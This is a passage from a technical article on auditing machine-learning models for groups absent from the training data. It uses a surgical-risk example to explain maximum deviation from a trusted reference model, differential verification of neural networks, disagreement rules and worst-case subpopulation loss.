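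The tester therefore needs evidence from outside the search that the reference is right about women, such as a study that validated it on female patients. If there is none, the tester could use a published complication rate for women as a constant reference. That rate would come from women, but using it would count every justified difference between one woman and another as a deviation. Wei and colleagues say that using more than one reference may help. They also warn that someone could deliberately choose a reference that hides a model's problems, and they recommend documenting the choice transparently.

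### Choosing the inputs to search

The certification set can be as simple as a box, which is a range for each input. In the example, the women's set contains every combination of an age from 40 to 80 and a haemoglobin value from 11 to 16.

A box works less well when there are many inputs, because most combinations of values may look nothing like a real record. In that case, Wei and colleagues include every point within a radius $r$ of some record in a dataset. They first rescale each numerical input so that one unit is one standard deviation. The distance they use lets each input vary by up to $r$ independently of the others, so the "ball" around each record is a box. The certification set is just the dataset when $r = 0$, and it grows with $r$ until it covers the whole input space.

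The records at the centres need no outcomes, so the clinic with 600 unlabelled women's records could centre the balls on those.

If the hospital had only men's records to start from, the result would depend heavily on the radius. Suppose these records fill the men's ranges, haemoglobin has a standard deviation of 1, and ages stay between 40 and 80. The search then gives:

| Radius | Lowest haemoglobin reached | Largest deviation |
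|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 0.145 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 0.146 |
| 1 | 12 | 0.204 |
| 2 | 11 | 0.400 |

At a radius of 0.5, the balls include some values that are normal in women, but the result is almost the same as for men. The search does not reach the woman with a haemoglobin of 11 until the radius is 2. By then it also includes values up to 19, which are outside the normal range for both sexes.

Sex is not an input in this model. When it is, developers often use one-hot coding, which gives each category its own column. A man has 1 in the "male" column and 0 in the "female" column, and a woman has the reverse. Switching between them changes both columns by 1, so a ball around a man's record contains no women until its radius reaches 1. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, the largest deviation for linear and additive models jumped at this radius because every categorical input could then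 change.

The women who appear at this point are men's records with the sex changed. Their other measurements are within one standard deviation of some man's, and a man who has had prostate cancer becomes a woman who has had it. Balls centred on unlabelled women's records avoid this problem because they start from measurements that real women have. They also contain women at every radius, including zero.

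Even then, a wide enough ball will include records that cannot exist. Some of the solutions that Wei and colleagues found in the census data were female husbands, which they consider impossible because they define a husband as male, whatever the sex of his spouse. These combinations contributed much less to the deviation than inputs such as education and working hours. In the Lending Club data, fixed formulas relate income, instalments and the ratio of debt to income, and it was unclear whether the solutions satisfied them.

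The set should include improbable records but not impossible ones. Including impossible records can raise the maximum deviation but never lower it, since the search still covers all the possible ones. A small maximum therefore still limits how far the model departs from the trusted one on possible records, even if the set includes some impossible ones. When the maximum is large, the tester has to check whether the record that produced it could exist.

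Wei and colleagues leave the general treatment of impossible combinations to future work. In simple cases, the tester can search one box of women that excludes "husband" and another box of men that excludes "wife", then take the larger result. This becomes impractical when many inputs constrain each other, because the number of boxes multiplies.

### How the search works for different models

A tester cannot try every possible record, because even a single continuous input has infinitely many values. The tester may be able to use the models' structure instead, but how much this helps depends on the type of model.

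If the assessed model and the reference are both decision trees, both outputs are constant wherever a leaf of one overlaps a leaf of the other, so each overlapping pair has a single deviation. Each leaf is a set of ranges, so two leaves overlap if their ranges overlap for every feature. The tester lists the pairs that overlap somewhere in the certification set, calculates the deviation for each and takes the largest. The result is exact, and a tree with 50 leaves and a reference with 8 need at most 400 comparisons.

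If a tree is trained only on men, and none of them has a haemoglobin below 13, it cannot learn to split at a lower value. It puts a woman with 11 in the same leaf as similar men with 13 and gives her their estimate. The largest deviation may therefore not grow when the search moves beyond men's values, and Wei and colleagues found that for trees it stayed the same as the radius increased. This makes a tree's outputs less extreme, but they may still be wrong for women.

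**Linear and additive models.** An additive model calculates a separate contribution from each input and adds them up:

$$f(x) = g^{-1}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{d} f_j(x_j)\Big)$$

Here $d$ is the number of inputs, $f_j$ is the contribution of input $j$, and $g^{-1}$ converts the total into the output, for example log-odds into a probability. The hospital's model has this form, and both of its contributions are straight lines, but additive models can also use curves or steps.

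If the reference is a tree, the tester can check one leaf at a time. The reference is constant within a leaf, so the largest deviation there occurs where the model's total is either highest or lowest. Each leaf is a box, so the value of one input does not restrict the others. The tester can therefore find the highest total by maximising each input's contribution separately and adding the results, and the lowest by minimising each one. The work grows linearly with the number of inputs, whereas the work of searching all combinations would grow exponentially.

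The surgeons' rule is a tree with two leaves, so each sex requires four totals. For women aged 65 and over, the contribution from age is highest at 80 and that from haemoglobin is highest at 11. The total is −3 + 0.8 + 2.4 = 0.2, which corresponds to a risk of 0.550 and a deviation of 0.400. None of the other three totals for women gives a larger deviation. For men, the largest deviation comes from the lowest total for those aged 65 and over, −3 + 0.2 − 2.4 = −5.2, which corresponds to a risk of 0.005.

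If the reference is also additive, the difference between the two totals is a sum of contributions, so the same method works. However, it measures the difference between the totals, not between the probabilities. For the model and the risk score made for men, the difference in log-odds is 0.1 × (14 − haemoglobin), which is at most 0.3 in women. Wei and colleagues leave open how to find the exact largest difference in probability when both models are additive.

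Tree ensembles, such as random forests and boosted trees, combine the outputs of many trees. Each patient falls into one leaf of every tree, and the combination of leaves determines the output. With 100 trees of 8 leaves each, there are 8¹⁰⁰ combinations, but no patient can fall into most of them because they contain leaves that don't overlap.

Wei and colleagues represent every leaf, including those of the reference tree, as a point in a network, and connect two points if their leaves overlap. A clique is a set of points that are all connected to each other. A clique with one leaf from each tree corresponds to a region where both models have constant outputs, so the task is to find the clique with the largest deviation.

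The search builds cliques one tree at a time and drops any that cannot exceed the largest deviation found so far. Suppose a forest averages three trees, the reference gives 0.15, and the best complete clique so far averages 0.40, a deviation of 0.25. The search then reaches a partial clique in which the first two trees give 0.20 and 0.30. If the highest compatible leaf in the third tree gives 0.55 and the lowest possible value is zero, the forest's average must lie between about 0.17 and 0.35. The deviation from the reference is then at most 0.20, so the search drops this partial clique.

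The tester can stop the search at any time and still have bounds on the maximum deviation. The best complete clique found so far gives the lower bound, and the most optimistic estimate for the remaining combinations gives the upper bound. Wei and colleagues limited their searches to two hours. The upper bound is more useful for a safety check because it applies to every record in the certification set, including those the search never reached.

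The methods above require full access to the structure of both models. A hospital that buys its model from a company may have to treat it as a black box, able only to submit records and read the outputs. The hospital can still search for the largest deviation by querying the model, concentrating on regions where it has already found large deviations. The gap between the true maximum and the largest deviation found after $q$ queries is called the simple regret.

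Wei and colleagues use known results to bound this regret when the difference between the models changes smoothly enough. If neither model has a usable structure, the bound shrinks in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{\ln q}{q}\right)^{\frac{1}{\upsilon+2}}$$

where $\upsilon$ is larger when more of the certification set has a deviation close to the maximum. If both models are simple enough to divide into a few smooth pieces, the tester can overlay the pieces and search each resulting region separately. The bound then shrinks in proportion to

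$$\left(\frac{\pi}{q}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{d+2\beta}}$$

where $\pi$ is the number of regions and $\beta$ describes how smooth the difference is within them. Wei and colleagues argue that this is usually a much better bound, because $\upsilon$ can be very large for a black box. If only one of the two models has such a structure, they find no improvement over two black boxes.

Even the better bound shrinks slowly when there are many inputs. With $\beta = 1$, halving the bound takes 16 times as many queries for two inputs and 1,024 times as many for eight, the number used in the PROCAM score. The formulas also leave out constants that the tester may not know. A tester can therefore use queries to prove that a model deviates by at least 0.40 somewhere, but in practice can rarely prove that it never deviates by more.

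### Comparing two neural networks

Wei and colleagues had no tailored method for neural networks and left this to future work. They considered replacing the network with a simple approximation $\hat f$ and adding two deviations:

$$\max_{x \in C} D(f, f_0) \le \max_{x \in C} D(f, \hat f) + \max_{x \in C} D(\hat f, f_0)$$

This holds if $D$ behaves like a distance. The last term may be easy to calculate, but the middle one requires a guarantee that the approximation is close to the network everywhere in the set. They knew of no explanation method that provides one.

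Most research on verifying neural networks concerns a single network in a small region of its input space. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, a 2026 paper, still describes local robustness as the most widely studied property. A network is locally robust at a record if its answer stays the same for every input within a small ball around that record, whether or not that answer is sensible.

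A smaller line of research compares two networks. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) presents VeryDiff, a tool that tries to prove that two networks' outputs never differ by more than a chosen amount $\varepsilon$ for inputs in a given region. Calculating each network's output range separately and comparing the ranges can overstate the difference. If one network multiplies an input between 0 and 1 by 0.80 and the other multiplies it by 0.78, their separate ranges are 0 to 0.80 and 0 to 0.78, which would allow a difference of 0.80. Since both networks receive the same input, the real difference is at most 0.02.

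VeryDiff therefore follows the difference itself through the layers. It starts at zero. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the values that reach the next layer in the two networks, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weights and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the constants added, the new difference is

$$W_1(x_1 - x_2) + (W_1 - W_2)\,x_2 + (b_1 - b_2)$$

The networks then replace negative values with zero. If both values are certainly positive, the difference stays the same, and if both are certainly negative, it becomes zero. In some of the remaining cases, VeryDiff can only enclose the difference in a slightly larger range. If the final range is within $\varepsilon$, the proof is complete. Otherwise, VeryDiff splits the input region in half and repeats the analysis on each half.

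The tested networks had between 5 and 784 inputs, and the largest had three hidden layers of 1,024 units. On networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, VeryDiff proved agreement in 150 cases, compared with 121 for the best competing tool. On networks that recognise handwritten digits, it proved agreement in 352 cases, compared with 175. But it found fewer digit inputs on which the networks differed by more than $\varepsilon$ (62 compared with 110), which is a drawback for anyone who wants to show an expert a patient on whom the models disagree.

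The input regions for the digits covered only small changes to particular images, and Teuber and colleagues doubt that small balls around data points are a meaningful specification. To cover larger regions, they propose a weaker requirement, that the two networks choose the same category whenever the reference is sufficiently confident. On small networks for classifying particle collisions at CERN, with regions measured in standard deviations of the inputs, VeryDiff proved this in 77 cases, compared with 18 for a leading general tool. For an absent group, however, this requirement is useful only if the reference's confidence is a reliable sign that it is right, and a reference trained on men can be confidently wrong about women.

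A more basic limitation is that these networks were near copies of each other. Developers had made the second by removing parts of the first, sometimes with further training. Teuber and colleagues say their method's advantage may shrink as the weights become more different, and the method needs networks with the same number of layers. A hospital's new network and its old points system have no matching weights to compare.

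*Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration* (Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani, 2024) presents a method that calculates the probability that two models, which can be of different types, disagree on inputs from a given distribution. One experiment compared a network with only three inputs and three hidden layers of 32 units to a random forest of eight trees, in balls around 100 test records. At a radius of 0.1, the models agreed everywhere in 78 of the balls, disagreed with a probability below 10% in another 10, and disagreed with a probability above 10% in the remaining 12. The calculation took 50 minutes or more on average for each of those 12 balls, so the method is far from practical for networks as large as those VeryDiff handled.

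It also needs a distribution of women's records, which a tester without such records doesn't have. Morettin and colleagues use a uniform distribution when no better one is available. In the haemoglobin example, if every combination in the women's box were equally likely, the deviation would exceed 0.20 in about 9% of the box. This is a useful measure of how common large deviations are among possible inputs, but the share of actual women affected could be much larger or smaller.

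Four papers from 2026 extend these methods, mostly for purposes other than testing on a missing group. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* adapts VeryDiff's method of tracking differences to verify the robustness of one network over its whole input space. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* compares networks by splitting the problem into parts and using bounds to discard some of them. *SimCert* certifies with a stated probability that a compressed network behaves like the original, and criticises earlier tools for giving no diagnosis when a proof fails. For much larger models, *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* checks whether two implementations of the same model agree. This can catch programming mistakes, but not the model's errors about women, which both implementations would share.

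### Whether the worst case is too conservative

One objection is that a hospital could reject a good model because of one patient who will never arrive. Wei and colleagues concede that some of the high values in their experiments may come from an overly strict measure. They expect that a version relying more on how often inputs occur would be less conservative but might give a weaker guarantee.

The haemoglobin example fits their reply that harmful outputs often come from inputs not represented in the data. No man in the training data had a haemoglobin of 11, but it may be fairly common among the hospital's female patients. Ignoring that value because it was absent from the training data would defeat the purpose of the test.

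The reply is weaker on how far the search should extend. In a linear model, the largest deviation usually lies at the edge of the certification set, so its size depends on where the tester puts that edge. If the hospital allowed haemoglobin values down to 10, the maximum for women would rise from 0.400 to 0.581 with no change to the model. The search cannot determine whether a woman with a haemoglobin of 10 could plausibly be a patient, so somebody has to decide that on medical grounds. A hospital that reports a maximum deviation of 0.400 should therefore also report that its search stopped at a haemoglobin of 11.

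## Reporting the largest deviation by age band and by decision-tree leaf

A maximum of 0.400 for women doesn't tell the hospital whether the model departs from the surgeons' rule for women of all ages or only for the oldest. The hospital can find out by dividing the certification set into parts and searching each part separately. If the parts $C_1, \dots, C_K$ together cover the whole set $C$, then

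$$\max_{x \in C} D\big(f(x), f_0(x)\big) = \max_{k}\, \max_{x \in C_k} D\big(f(x), f_0(x)\big)$$

If the parts cover every input, the overall maximum deviation is the largest number in the breakdown, because the input with that deviation lies in at least one part. This holds even when the parts overlap. Combining averages also requires each group's share of the patients, which the hospital may not know for an absent group. If the overall maximum is larger than every number in the breakdown, some inputs are in none of the parts, such as patients whose sex is not recorded.

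Wei and colleagues suggest age groups as one possible breakdown. Splitting the haemoglobin example by sex and at age 65 gives:

| Patients | Trusted rule | Model's lowest estimate | Model's highest estimate | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men under 65 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.119 | 0.069, above the rule |
| Men 65 and over | 0.15 | 0.005 | 0.198 | 0.145, below the rule |
| Women under 65 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.401 | 0.351, above the rule |
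| Women 65 and over | 0.15 | 0.012 | 0.550 | 0.400, above the rule |

The problem extends beyond the oldest women. A woman just under 65 with a haemoglobin of 11 gets an estimate of 0.401, eight times the rule's.

The direction of a deviation matters as much as its size. For older men, the model's largest deviation is below the rule, so if the rule is right, surgeons may overlook a man at real risk. For women, the largest deviations are above the rule, and surgeons may refuse or postpone operations that were safe enough. But the last column gives only the larger of the upward and downward deviations. The model's estimates for older women also go as low as 0.012, which is 0.138 below the rule and almost as far below it as for older men. A hospital that worries most about missed complications needs the model's lowest estimate as well as its largest deviation.

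Comparisons between rows also need care, because a group with a wider range of possible inputs tends to have a larger maximum. If the search covers only haemoglobin values from 13 to 16, the range that both sexes can have, the maximum for both women and men is 0.069 below age 65 and 0.138 from age 65. The model doesn't use sex, so all of the excess for women comes from haemoglobin values between 11 and 13, which no man in the example has.

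### Choosing between age bands and leaves

Age bands are easy for doctors and patients to read. If the hospital fixes them before the search, nobody can choose the boundaries to make a model look good, and the hospital can reuse them for the next model. But a band may contain several values of the reference. In a band of women aged 60 to 69, for example, the largest deviation is 0.351, just before the 65th birthday. On the birthday, the deviation drops to 0.251 because the surgeons' rule jumps from 0.05 to 0.15, while the model's estimate stays the same. Part of the deviation on either side of the birthday may therefore come from the crudeness of the rule, and one number for the whole band would not reveal this.

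A leaf of the reference tree avoids this problem, because the reference is constant within it. The tester can describe the leaf by the model's lowest output, its highest output and the reference value. For linear and additive models, the search already produces all three. Experts who approved the tree will also know its leaves, so they can judge whether an output of 0.55 is plausible for the people in one of them.

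Leaves are harder for anyone else to read, especially if each one involves four or five conditions, and they change whenever the hospital changes its reference. They can also hide an absent group completely. The surgeons' rule has only two leaves, with maximum deviations of 0.351 and 0.400. Both maximums come from women, but reporting by leaf alone doesn't show this. A reference tree fitted to men's records would have the same defect, since it could not have learned to split on sex. The hospital should therefore split each leaf into men and women, which gives the four rows of the table.

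Neither report shows how many patients are affected, so it helps to print each maximum with the input that produced it. But the maxima don't have the sampling error that makes error rates unreliable in small subgroups. Once the hospital has settled on the models and the certification set, an exact search finds the exact maximum, even for a group with no records.

### The Adult Income data, leaf by leaf

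Wei and colleagues did this kind of breakdown on Adult Income, a set of US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Their reference was an eight-leaf decision tree with 85.0% accuracy. It splits first on whether the person is married, and then on education, capital gains and capital losses. It does not split on sex or age, so a breakdown by leaf alone would not give results for women or for people over 65.

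They compared two models with this tree. One was a logistic regression, a linear model on the log-odds scale, with 84.8% accuracy. The other was an Explainable Boosting Machine, an additive model whose contributions are step functions learned from data, with 86.2% accuracy. For each leaf, they plotted the model's lowest and highest log-odds and the reference value against the radius of the balls around the test records. These plots also show the jump at a radius of 1, where categories become free to change. The additive model reached its widest possible range in every leaf by a radius of 1.2. The logistic regression reached its lowest possible output as soon as the radius exceeded 1, but in most leaves did not reach its highest. A report that gives results by leaf should therefore state the radius, since results for the same model can differ greatly between 0.9 and 1.1.

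Using log-odds instead of probabilities can change which subgroup looks worst. In the haemoglobin example, the largest deviations in log-odds are 3.26 for younger men, 3.47 for older men, 2.54 for younger women and 2.67 for older women. Both groups of men now look worse than both groups of women, because an estimate of 0.005 where the rule gives 0.15 is a very large deviation in log-odds. The hospital should decide which scale matches the harm it cares about before it looks at the results.

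The logistic regression deviated most in leaves 6 and 8, and the additive model deviated most in leaf 12 at most radii. The tree gives people in leaf 6, who have high capital gains, a 0.965 probability of a high income (about 3.3 in log-odds). It gives people in leaf 12, who are also married and well educated, a probability of 0.996 (about 5.5 in log-odds). The next table shows where each model's estimate was lowest in these leaves. The additive model's values are often ranges because its output is constant within each step.

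| Leaf and model | Radius | Age | Hours worked a week | Other values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, logistic regression | 0 | 23 | 15 | Education level 9, works in sales, never married |
| 6, logistic regression | 0.4 | 22.5 | 30.1 | Education level 4, works in transport, never married |
| 6, logistic regression | Above 1 | 17 | 1 | Education level 1, works in other services, never married |
| 12, additive model | 0 | 29 | 40 | Capital gain of $7,298, no capital loss, private employer |
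| 12, additive model | 0.4 | 20.5–23.5 | 2.1–11.9 | Capital gain of $5,095–5,119, capital loss up to $78, state employee |
| 12, additive model | No limit | 17–23.5 | 1–20.5 | Capital gain of $5,095–5,119, capital loss of $1,598–1,759, works without pay |

At radius 0, the worst inputs are real people from the test data. As the radius grows, the search assembles a person with every characteristic the model associates with a low income, and the contributions add up even where each is small. The values don't always change steadily, because the worst input can switch from near one record to near another. Wei and colleagues regard the resulting combinations of characteristics as improbable in some cases, but not impossible.

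The capital gain in leaf 12 settles at $5,095–5,119, the lowest values the leaf permits. As on the 65th birthday, the deviation is largest at the edge of a region where the reference is very confident. From radii just below 1 upward, the worst input in leaf 12 also has "American Indian or Eskimo" as its race. Wei and colleagues say this fits the lower incomes of that group in the United States. The result also shows that the model lowers its estimate because of race. This would be a serious problem if a lender wanted to use the model, because the law forbids lending decisions that depend explicitly on applicants' demographics.

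For these extreme cases, a domain expert may be able to decide whether high capital gains should count for more than low education and short working hours. If not, Wei and colleagues suggest being cautious about both models, and perhaps combining them or declining to predict.

Wei and colleagues also examined how the maximum deviation changes with model complexity. Decision trees with 9 or 10 leaves deviated from the reference by at most 0.114, and the maximum remained moderate up to 26 leaves. For logistic regression, allowing larger weights first raised both accuracy and deviation, but then accuracy stayed at about 85.2% while the deviation kept growing. They consider this second stage undesirable because it suggests more risk for no gain in accuracy. The number of steps in the additive model made less difference. For random forests, the upper bound on the deviation fell as the number of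 trees increased, possibly because averaging more trees makes the output smoother.

### What to do about a large deviation

In the additive model for income, capital loss contributed most to the largest deviation. At radii of 0.8 and above, the worst input had a capital loss between $1,598 and $1,759, where the model's curve dips. The dip is odd because people who report capital losses to offset their gains usually have high incomes, and Wei and colleagues call it a possible artefact. A reviewer should count the training records in that interval, look at their incomes and refit the model on different samples of the data. If the dip appears in only some of the refitted models, the developer should smooth the curve or merge the step with its neighbours. If it persists, it may have a real cause, such as a tax rule that applies to those amounts, and the reviewer should find that cause before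 approving the model.

The mortgage data came from applications made in 2018, of which lenders had approved nearly 93%. The reference tree had an AUC of 0.750, while the best additive models reached 0.800. One of these models exceeded the tree's estimate most in leaf 2, where debt takes up more than 52% of income and the tree gives a low probability of approval. In every case the applicant had requested preapproval, which strongly raises the additive model's estimate. At radius 0, the worst case was a real application with debt at 55% of income and a loan for 74% of the property's value.

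Wei and colleagues say that an expert might prefer the tree's decision and continue to reject applicants with so much debt. The lender could then keep that decision for the leaf, whatever the additive model predicts. More data might help, but these records show whether a lender approved the loan, not whether the borrower repaid it. Even if the model is right that lenders approved most indebted applicants who requested preapproval, those loans may have been bad ones, and the reviewer would need repayment records to find out.

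In leaf 14, mentioned earlier, the tree gives everybody a 65% chance of approval, and the additive model's deviation from it may be an improvement. At radius 0, the additive model falls furthest below the tree's figure for a Californian with an income of $77,000 who wants to borrow 95% of the value of a $415,000 property. By a radius of 0.4, the search has moved to the edge of the leaf, to an applicant with an income of at most $28,500 and debt at 52% of income who wants to borrow at least the full value of a $120,000 property. It seems reasonable to give this applicant a lower chance than the Californian. The reviewer should take applications from this leaf that neither model was trained on, sort them by the additive model's estimate, and check whether lenders approved fewer of those with low estimates. If they did, the tree is too simple here, and the developer could improve the reference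 by splitting the leaf.

The hospital can't carry out that last check for an absent group, because it has no outcomes for women with a haemoglobin of 11. It has to rely on doctors' knowledge of what such a value means, or collect records.

### Rules that describe where two models disagree

A tester can report deviations by leaf only if the reference model is a tree. When both models are complicated, the tester can instead train a new, simple model to predict where they disagree. One reason to do this, which Nair, Mattetti and colleagues give in *What Changed?*, is that retraining a model may change its outputs for some customer segments without changing its overall accuracy.

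An exact comparison can also be too slow. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites a proof by Vidal and Schiffer that even deciding whether a single tree is equivalent to a tree ensemble is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

An early version of the idea searches for subgroups with simple descriptions. In *Controversy Rules*, Zeev-Ben-Mordehai, Duivesteijn and Pechenizkiy (2018) trained five classifiers to predict who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. They scored each subgroup by the classifiers' average disagreement, where 0 means that all of them agree and 1 would be an even split. The score for all passengers was 0.294. It was 0.842 for the 52 men in first or second class who boarded at Cherbourg and 0.830 for the 88 women in third class who boarded at Southampton. In both subgroups, sex and class predicted opposite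 outcomes, since women and richer passengers were more likely to survive. The search ignored subgroups with fewer than 4% of the passengers, so it could not report on groups that were very small or missing from the data.

*Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (Rida, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) presents DeltaXplainer, which trains a decision tree to predict where two models disagree. It takes the records used to build both models and labels each one 1 if the models give different answers and 0 if they give the same answer, so it needs no true outcomes. Each leaf that predicts disagreement becomes a rule, such as "salary above 170,825 and education level of at most 6". The user sets the minimum share of records in a leaf, and a higher minimum gives fewer and shorter rules.

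Rida and colleagues tested the method on pairs of models built before and after an artificial change in the data. They measured precision (the share of flagged records on which the models really disagree) and recall (the share of all disagreements that the rules flag). These are the averages for a dataset of electricity prices:

| Change in the data | Smallest leaf | Precision | Recall | Number of rules |
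|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight noise | 1% of records | 0.52 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| Slight noise | 10% of records | None | None | 0 |
| Shuffled values | 1% of records | 0.57 | 0.51 | 30.3 |
| Shuffled values | 10% of records | 0.60 | 0.47 | 2.6 |
| Abrupt shift | 1% of records | 0.86 | 0.82 | 7.5 |
| Abrupt shift | 10% of records | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.9 |

The method worked well after an abrupt shift, when the disagreements were concentrated in a few large regions. After slight noise, the disagreements were small and scattered, and the rules missed three-quarters of them even with small leaves. With the larger leaves, the method produced no rules although the models still disagreed, so an empty list of rules doesn't show that two models agree.

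In *Understanding Prediction Discrepancies in Machine Learning Classifiers*, Renard, Laugel and Detyniecki (2021) found that classifiers whose performance differed by less than 5% still disagreed on 10.64% to 28.81% of records, depending on the dataset. Their method, Discrepancy Intervals Generation (DIG), finds the borders of such disagreements more precisely. It connects nearby training records that get different predictions, or on which the classifiers already disagree, then repeatedly halves the line between them to find where the disagreement begins and ends. In one example, a model refuses a loan to a 38-year-old, and DIG finds that similar models disagree about applicants between 38 and 40.

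On five datasets, 83% to 97% of a typical interval's length lay in a region of disagreement. DIG was less reliable at detecting whether a new record was in such a region. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, ranged from 0.97 on an artificial dataset to 0.45 on one about customer departures. DIG searches only between existing records, so if all the records came from men, every line would connect two men and none would reach a haemoglobin of 11.

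*Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models* (Haldar, Saha and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for showing disagreements between two models as part of each model's reasoning. The method approximates both models with a joint decision tree. The two approximations share the same questions near the top of the tree and separate lower down. A reader can see, for instance, that the models treat homeowners alike but differ on certain renters.

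Across 13 datasets, with two pairs of models for each, the joint trees needed about 21 rules on average, compared with 337 when a separate tree was fitted to each model. Their precision was about the same, but their recall was 23% lower in relative terms. On Adult Income, the results depended heavily on the pair. For two models that disagreed on 20% of records, the joint tree had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.88. For a pair that disagreed on only 8%, precision was 0.46 and recall 0.16, so the rules missed most of the disagreements. Splitting the leaves further where the imitations differed raised precision for this pair to 0.59, but across all the datasets it lowered recall by about 15%.

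In one of their case studies, an advertiser had altered a model to reduce bias, because the original predicted too many purchases by people who did not own their homes. The joint tree showed that the change made this problem worse for some non-homeowners outside the ages of 25 to 34, for whom the altered model predicted purchases where the original had not.

Any method that imitates a model with a small tree can miss some of the model's behaviour. *ReasonX* (2026) fitted a tree three questions deep to a boosted ensemble, and the tree matched the ensemble's predictions 92.1% of the time. The remaining 7.9% could include the inputs on which the ensemble deviates most from a reference. Deeper trees would follow the ensemble more closely but have more complex rules.

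A learned region describes where two models tend to give different answers among the available records, usually without measuring how far apart those answers are. Haldar and colleagues record only whether the answers are the same or different, and they don't guarantee that their trees are the best possible. An exact maximum is the greatest distance between the two models over all inputs in the certification set, but it identifies one input rather than a region.

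In the haemoglobin example, suppose the hospital sends patients for further tests if their estimated risk exceeds 0.20. The surgeons' rule would send nobody and the model would send no men, so the two always agree on men's records. A tree trained to predict disagreement would therefore produce no rules, but an exact search would still find the deviation of 0.145 for older men. If the hospital adds its unlabelled women's records, the tree might produce the rule "haemoglobin below 12.5". This rule is useful, but it would flag a woman of 45 with a haemoglobin of 12, whom neither the surgeons' rule nor the model would send for tests, and miss a woman of 80 with 12.8, whom only the model would send.

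The hospital can combine the two approaches by dividing the certification set with the learned rule and then searching each part exactly. The largest deviation is 0.400 for women with a haemoglobin below 12.5 and 0.138 for all other women in the set. The 0.138 limit holds even though the rule that separates the two groups is only approximate.

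## Estimating the worst average loss over any subpopulation of a given size

The limit of 0.400 applies to the deviation from the surgeons' rule at a single input. If the hospital collects labelled records that include women, it can also look for the group of patients on which the model's average error is highest.

Li and colleagues define subpopulations by a set of attributes $Z$, such as age and sex, that the tester chooses. For a minimum share $\alpha$ of the data, their worst-case subpopulation loss is the highest average over any subpopulation at least that large:

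$$W_\alpha = \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}_\alpha} \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim Q}\big[\mu(Z)\big], \qquad \mu(z) = \mathbb{E}[\ell \mid Z = z]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one patient, and $\mu(z)$ is the conditional risk, the model's average loss among patients with attributes $z$. The set $\mathcal{Q}_\alpha$ contains every distribution $Q$ for which $P = aQ + (1-a)Q'$ for some distribution $Q'$ and some $a \ge \alpha$, where $P$ is the distribution of attributes in the data. The tester may therefore split the patients into two parts in any way that uses only $Z$, as long as the part being tested contains at least a fraction $\alpha$ of them. Patients with the same attributes can be split only at random.

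Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the hospital's test data look like this:

| Patients | Share of test data | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Men under 65 | 50% | 0.05 |
| Men 65 and over | 30% | 0.10 |
| Women under 65 | 15% | 0.20 |
| Women 65 and over | 5% | 0.40 |

The average loss over everybody is 0.105. To find the worst 20%, the tester starts with the group that has the highest loss and adds the next highest until they make up 20% of the population. These are all the women, with an average loss of (5 × 0.40 + 15 × 0.20) / 20 = 0.25. The worst 10% consists of the older women and a third of the younger ones, with an average loss of 0.30.

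The same procedure works for any attributes, including continuous ones. The worst-case loss is always the average of the conditional risk over its worst tail:

$$W_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q_{1-t}\,dt = \min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu(Z)-\eta)_+\big]\right\}$$

where $q_{1-t}$ is the level of conditional risk that a share $t$ of patients exceed, and $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values with zero. Investors use the same quantity, under the name conditional value-at-risk, for the average loss of a portfolio in its worst cases. The right-hand form turns a search over infinitely many subpopulations into a search for one number, the cut-off $\eta$. In the example, a cut-off of 0.20 gives 0.20 + (0.05 × 0.20) / 0.20 = 0.25, and no other cut-off gives less.

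### The smallest share with an acceptable loss

A hospital may find it easier to name a tolerable loss than a minimum share. Li and colleagues therefore define

$$\alpha^* = \inf\{\alpha : W_\alpha \le \bar\ell\,\}$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the highest acceptable loss. If the hospital accepts 0.20, $\alpha^*$ is 30%, because the women and a third of the older men have an average loss of (5 × 0.40 + 15 × 0.20 + 10 × 0.10) / 30 = 0.20. Every subpopulation that makes up at least 30% of the test data then has an acceptable loss. A small $\alpha^*$ is good news, since it means that only small subpopulations can exceed the limit.

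The next table shows what happens if the hospital removes the women from the test data.

| Minimum share | Worst loss, all patients | Worst loss, women removed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0.105 | 0.07 |

The worst 5% now has a loss of 0.10 instead of 0.40, and $\alpha^*$ falls to zero, the best possible value. But the model is just as wrong about women as before. If women were missing only from the training data, the test would still include their losses, as in the column for all patients.

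The women's share of the test data still matters. A worst loss of 0.25 at a share of 20% could still mean that the model is wrong about every patient in some group of 5%, because the other 15% could have a loss of zero. Li and colleagues suggest choosing $\alpha$ based on the size of the smallest group the tester wants to protect. In the warfarin data, the smallest group defined by race among patients aged 50 and over makes up about 5%, so they use 5%.

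The choice of attributes matters as much, and useful choices lie between two extremes. If $Z$ contains only age, the worst 20% has a loss of 0.14, because each age group mixes women with a larger number of men. If $Z$ contains all the inputs and the true outcome, the tester can pick out individual mistakes, and the worst 10% has a loss of 1, as it would for any model that is wrong about at least 10% of patients.

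### Estimating the conditional risk from individual losses

The tester sees whether the model was right about each patient but has to estimate the conditional risk. Averaging the losses in each group is enough when there are four groups, but not when the attributes include age in years, race, blood results and medical history, because hardly any two patients share the same values for all of them.

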